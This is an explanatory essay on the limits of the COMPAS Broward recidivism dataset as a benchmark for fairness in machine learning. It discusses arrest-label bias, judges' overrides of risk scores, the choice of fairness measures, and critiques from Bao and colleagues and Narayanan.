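Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that rearrest data magnifies racial disparities, so fairness constraints can correct this distortion, and an apparent loss of accuracy may not be real.

The invented example shows that this is possible, but only for some constraints. The model flags 390 people in group A and 360 in group B, although equal numbers reoffend. Requiring it to flag the same share of each group would bring the true detection rates closer together. Requiring equal true positive rates on the arrest data would change nothing, because the model already has them. If group A really did reoffend more often, flagging equal shares could introduce a new distortion. The choice of constraint therefore depends on the true rates of reoffending, which the data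 lacks.

### Criminal history, race and missing outcomes

Policing affects the inputs as well as the label, since a criminal record is partly a record of past contact with the police. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who recalled from her time as a public defender in New Orleans that three past arrests suggested little about a Black man except that he lived in the city, but suggested serious trouble for a white man. A model that predicts new arrests from old ones may be accurate partly because both reflect police attention. Whoever prepares the data must also decide whether to count old offences, or convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime.

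The file gives each defendant's race as officials recorded it. Its categories list Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity and omit Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Bao and colleagues cite a study by Lum and colleagues of other criminal justice records, in which officers' descriptions of race were inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as Black. If the same is true in Broward, the comparison group of white defendants depends partly on how officers classified Hispanic people. Repeated records for the same person can help estimate this kind of error, but the two-year file has only one row per defendant.

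The two-year follow-up period is a poor fit for decisions about release before trial, which cover the time until the case closes. Bao and colleagues point out that a later arrest starts a new case and calls for a new assessment, yet the two-year label uses that arrest to judge the original prediction. This objection applies more strongly to papers that present their models as pretrial tools than to audits of COMPAS itself, whose recidivism score is meant as a two-year prediction.

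Bao and colleagues also criticise using missed court dates to measure flight, because people often miss court for lack of transport or time off work. That criticism applies to pretrial tools in general, not to the label in the two-year file.

Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if released, so the labels are selective. ProPublica's requirement of two years outside custody stops a long sentence from counting as two years without reoffending, but it also removes people who spent long periods in custody. If those people tended to have high scores, the file understates the number of high-risk people, and tests of the score's accuracy may be less reliable.

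Custody can also change the outcomes that the data does record. Barenstein cites Cowgill's finding that COMPAS scores sometimes influence bail decisions and that the length of time on bail affects later recidivism. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, the data does not clearly indicate whether a defendant was detained or released before trial. A researcher who wants to adjust for detention therefore has to guess who was detained.

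The usual statistical adjustments assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, detention is unrelated to the risk of reoffending. Bao and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a judge may know details of the case or see relatives in the courtroom that the file doesn't record. Two defendants with identical entries may therefore differ in ways that led the judge to release one and detain the other.

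## Why a fairer result on this data need not mean fairer courts

Even if every record in the Broward data were correct, and police arrested everyone who reoffended and nobody else, a model with equal error rates on it could still lead to unequal treatment in court. Bao and colleagues argue that the effect of a score depends on the officials who use it, and that the prediction task itself favours some aims of criminal justice over others. Both objections apply to any risk assessment tool, so correcting the two-year file would not answer them.

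### From a score to a release

After a defendant is scored, officials make several decisions that affect release. Local authorities decide which scores lead to which recommendation. For example, each jurisdiction using the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, sets its own thresholds for unsupervised release and for release under conditions. In most places, a judge then follows or overrides the recommendation, though some make part of this automatic, as Kentucky does when it releases defendants rated low risk. If the judge grants bail, the defendant still has to pay it.

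The choice of threshold changes what "high risk" means. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10 to 42 percent across instruments. In Kentucky, only 26 percent of people with the highest scores on the Public Safety Assessment were rearrested. A methods paper that equalises error rates at a 50 percent cutoff may therefore be testing a threshold that courts never use, and the error rates may be unequal at the thresholds they do use.

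Authorities can also use a tool against its developer's advice. Guidance for the Public Safety Assessment advises against using it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, which adopted it in 2015, recommended detention for people with the highest scores. The guidance that Bao and colleagues cite dates from 2020, so it does not show what the county was told in 2015.

The effect of judges' overrides can be written as a formula. Among defendants who would not be rearrested if released, let *f* be the share the tool flags, *h* the share of flagged people whom judges detain, and *l* the share of unflagged people whom judges detain. Then

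**share detained = f × h + (1 − f) × l**

In the invented example below, the original tool has roughly the same false positive rates as COMPAS, and a fairer tool flags 32 percent of each group. Judges detain 80 percent of flagged defendants in both groups, 20 percent of unflagged Black defendants, and 10 percent of unflagged white defendants.

| Invented figures, people who would not be rearrested | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap (points) |
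|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original tool | 45% | 24% | 21 |
| Detained under the original tool | 47.0% | 26.8% | 20.2 |
| Flagged by the fairer tool | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| Detained under the fairer tool | 39.2% | 32.4% | 6.8 |

Here the fairer tool removes about two thirds of the gap in detention. If judges ignored the tool, *h* and *l* would be equal within each group and the new tool would change nothing. A methods paper can change *f*, but it cannot estimate *h* or *l* from the Broward data, which does not clearly record who was detained.

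Bao and colleagues cite studies in which many judges ignored a risk assessment tool's recommendations, even where the stated goal was to reduce jail populations. Other studies suggest that judges depart from the tool more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and more often when it recommends detention than when it recommends release. It is not yet clear whether these departures widen or narrow the racial gap in detention. The studies show that a fairness gain in the tool's recommendations can be lost in judges' decisions, but not how often.

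Bao and colleagues also quote the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who says the important question is whether using a tool produces more disparate outcomes than the status quo or other alternatives. Answering it requires comparing court outcomes with and without the tool, not just comparing two models on the same dataset.

### Values in the task and the measures

A prediction of rearrest estimates how much crime detention might prevent, but not the lasting harm it would do to the person and their community. Bao and colleagues argue that a tool built to reduce crime risk favours incapacitation (preventing crime by locking people up) over aims such as rehabilitation. Detention almost always looks effective when judged only by crime risk, because a person in jail has little opportunity to commit a new crime outside. Some of the legal scholars they cite argue that even a short detention is so damaging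 that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, but the label in the two-year file also counts new misdemeanours.

Each fairness measure also reflects a value judgment. *Beyond Incompatibility* makes this explicit by letting a decision maker weight three measures that an imperfect score cannot fully satisfy at once when base rates differ. One is calibration, and the other two require equal average scores across groups, either among people who have the outcome or among people who do not. The paper calls the choice of weights "deeply normative", and no dataset can show which weights are right. For recidivism, it suggests that lawmakers might give priority to sharing the burden of wrongful detention equally, since time in prison is a severe loss. For small loans, it proposes weights of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for balance among people who would repay and 0.15 for balance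 among people who would default. For large loans, it would give balance among people who would default more weight than balance among people who would repay.

Researchers who overlook the context can reverse the meaning of a measure, as happened in the manuscripts that treated "high risk" as the desirable result. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, which makes intuitive sense when a positive prediction is a benefit, such as a loan. In the Broward data, the positive label is a new arrest, so equal opportunity means that people who are rearrested have the same chance of a high-risk rating in each group. It places no limit on how often people who are not rearrested are rated high risk.

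Bao and colleagues give a second example, from papers that treat "granted bail" as the positive decision. Many defendants cannot afford bail and stay in jail, so a model could equalise bail decisions across groups while one group still stayed in jail more often.

Improving a risk tool also means taking a position on reform. A better tool may reduce harm now, but it can lend legitimacy to a system that some people want to replace. Bao and colleagues do not take a side, but they argue that anyone who designs such an algorithm is part of this debate, whether or not they intend to be.

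### How psychologists test risk tools

Psychologists have studied risk assessment instruments for decades, and Bao and colleagues contrast their standards with the usual practice in machine learning.

| | Psychologists' validation study | Typical machine-learning experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test how well an instrument works | Compare a new method with earlier ones |
| Scores examined | The full range | High or low, at one cutoff |
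| Main results | How well scores separate people with and without the outcome, and how well predicted risk matches observed risk | Accuracy and the gap between groups |
| Reporting | A checklist of 50 items | Often omits how the researchers prepared the data |

The checklist comes from the Risk Assessment Guidelines for Evaluating Efficacy, a statement meant to make studies easier to compare. Psychologists also follow standards for detecting test bias that educational and psychological associations wrote together. Criminologists follow these practices less closely.

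Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou showed that comparing each group's AUC, a common measure, can miss a disparity between the groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, and practitioners consider an AUC above 0.65 reasonable for deployment. Suppose everyone in group A scores 8 if they are later rearrested and 6 if not, while the scores in group B are 4 and 2. The AUC is a perfect 1 in both groups, yet the scores rank people in group A who are not rearrested as riskier than people in group B who are.

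The psychologists' standards also involve a value judgment. They include checking whether predicted risk matches observed risk in each group, which is close to the test Northpointe relied on. Applying them would therefore make a study of COMPAS more thorough, but it would not settle the company's dispute with ProPublica.

### What the critics recommend

Bao and colleagues tell researchers not to use criminal justice data, including COMPAS, as a generic real-world example to illustrate or benchmark a new fairness algorithm or measure. They also tell researchers not to draw broad conclusions about criminal justice practice from such datasets alone, because laws, practices and record-keeping vary from place to place.

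The paper "does not advocate completely avoiding datasets from CJ" (criminal justice). It encourages machine-learning researchers to work with criminal justice researchers, learn how courts would use a model, and describe the model's assumptions, limitations and possible consequences without overselling it. It admits that this is difficult on a conference timetable, since access to criminal justice data often requires an application months in advance.

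Bao and colleagues criticize methods papers, which use the data to show that a new technique beats its competitors. A substantive study usually applies standard methods to learn something about an instrument or the justice system. By this distinction, ProPublica's audit and Barenstein's reconstruction of the file are legitimate uses of records that Bao and colleagues don't want used for routine comparisons of algorithms.

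For reviewers, they recommend encouraging well-designed simulations when authors use COMPAS only because they feel they need a real-world dataset. They also list work that machine-learning researchers could do without a partner in criminal justice:

- write datasheets, which document how a dataset was made and what it is suitable for, and similar documents for models;
- identify the assumptions and values built into fairness algorithms;
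- test whether an algorithm still works when its assumptions are slightly wrong;
- study the weaknesses of common measures;
- examine whether benchmarks for systems like criminal justice can be useful and ethical at all.

### Replies from researchers who use the data

*Beyond Incompatibility* replies to Bao and colleagues directly. It presents its COMPAS results "only as a technical comparison" with earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues, and warns that the data has no reliable ground truth. This disclaimer makes readers less likely to take the results as advice to courts. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), a methods paper, is less careful and uses the recidivism records "as ground truth".

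That risk remains because the paper also discusses courts. The abstract suggests that the method may help to fulfil legal duties in criminal justice proceedings, and a later section explains how judges or lawmakers might set the weights. Those passages apply only if courts use such tools at all and the data are adequate. The paper also advises using the method only where ground truth is sufficiently reliable, and says that COMPAS does not meet this condition.

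The need for a comparison is also weaker than it appears, because the main result of Kleinberg and colleagues is a theorem that does not depend on the Broward data. An experiment on synthetic data can illustrate the theorem equally well, and *Beyond Incompatibility* includes one.

Even a purely technical comparison has to be reliable. If much of a fairness gap comes from the choice of training run, as the results in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* suggest, a method that closes the gap may be correcting a chance result of that run. Researchers can address this problem by repeating the runs. A disclaimer neither fixes it nor stops later authors from citing the experiment as a reason to do the same one again.

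Van Woerkom and colleagues defend the data on different grounds, though not in answer to Bao and colleagues, whom they do not cite. They argue that they need real-world data to test methods for explaining automated decisions, and they consider COMPAS a typical example of a data-driven system whose decisions have ethical, social or legal consequences.

Their own results give this argument mixed support. They tested whether defendants with riskier characteristics received scores at least as high as other defendants, and found that at most 7 percent of the risk scores were consistent when they ranked the characteristics by hand. This is probably because ProPublica's data lacks many of the inputs to COMPAS, so the test revealed little about how the tool calculates risk. But they also discovered the faulty conversion from raw scores to deciles, which they could not have done with a simulation.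 The data was useful for this because they examined the records themselves, which researchers rarely do in a routine benchmark experiment.

The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* finds that COMPAS has a more realistic prediction task than Adult and is much more recent than German Credit, whose records date from the 1970s. All three datasets come from human processes, record protected attributes and have different base rates across groups, which the survey counts as their basic merit. Using them can signal that researchers know the field's usual practices and did not invent data to suit their algorithm. But the survey advises scepticism about sweeping real-world claims based on them. It also raises a privacy problem, since the COMPAS data links criminal histories to obvious identifiers, making defendants trivial to identify.

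### Simulations and other datasets

In a simulation, the researcher can set the true rate of offending, the chance of arrest and the way judges respond to scores, which the Broward data lacks, and then check whether a method improves outcomes as well as error rates. But the researcher also chooses the conditions under which the method succeeds. *Beyond Incompatibility* raises a related difficulty with simulating missing data, which is that there is no limit to the causal structures one could assume.

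Researchers can partly answer this by testing a method under many assumptions and reporting where it fails. Such testing seems better than using COMPAS for a paper that disclaims any real-world conclusion, because the main advantage of real data is its connection to the world.

In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed newer census data, with a datasheet, to replace the Adult dataset. Census data avoids some of the faults of the COMPAS data but not others. The original Adult task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and both accuracy and fairness are sensitive to that threshold. Respondents report their own income, so policing does not distort the label, although people tend to under-report. The task is also unlikely to mislead anyone about courts. But *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls it contrived, with little apparent social use, so predicting income more fairly is even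 further from a real decision than predicting rearrest more fairly.

Other criminal justice datasets are closer to real decisions and share more of the problems. The survey lists several, including State Court Processing Statistics and Recidivism of Felons on Probation. Bao and colleagues extend their argument to parole and probation, where closer supervision can affect which violations officers record. A person who returns to prison for breaking a supervision rule can't be rearrested outside, so the data doesn't show whether they would have reoffended. A dataset from the right jurisdiction would improve a study of that jurisdiction, but using it as a generic benchmark would invite the same objections.

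### Fairness as too narrow a question

Narayanan (2025) makes a more radical criticism in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they might commit is controversial whatever their race. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge a score, and a tool can distract from deeper reform. Equalizing error rates resolves none of these objections. In the invented example above, the fairer tool narrows the gap partly by detaining more white defendants who would not have been rearrested.

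Bao and colleagues want fairness research on criminal justice to take more account of its context. Narayanan doubts that fairness should be the main question. Writing about automated hiring and social services, he argues that the algorithm is often a bandage over a broken institution, which makes a fairness correction "a bandage for a bandage". He still considers equal error rates meaningful, but only as a diagnostic that might reveal discrimination in the wider system, never as a constraint to satisfy, which is how many methods papers on the Broward data use them.

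Narayanan acknowledges evidence on the other side. Public pressure over discrimination led Amazon to scrap a biased résumé screener, and British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He also concedes that it is unclear whether fairness work in areas such as hiring makes injustice worse or just fails to reduce it, because the claim that small improvements delay deeper reform is hard to test.

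He instead proposes using social science methods to study the whole system of rules, officials and software. For a court, that would include whether defendants can appeal, how judges respond to scores and how detention affects people's lives. The two-year file records none of this, so researchers would have to collect new data.
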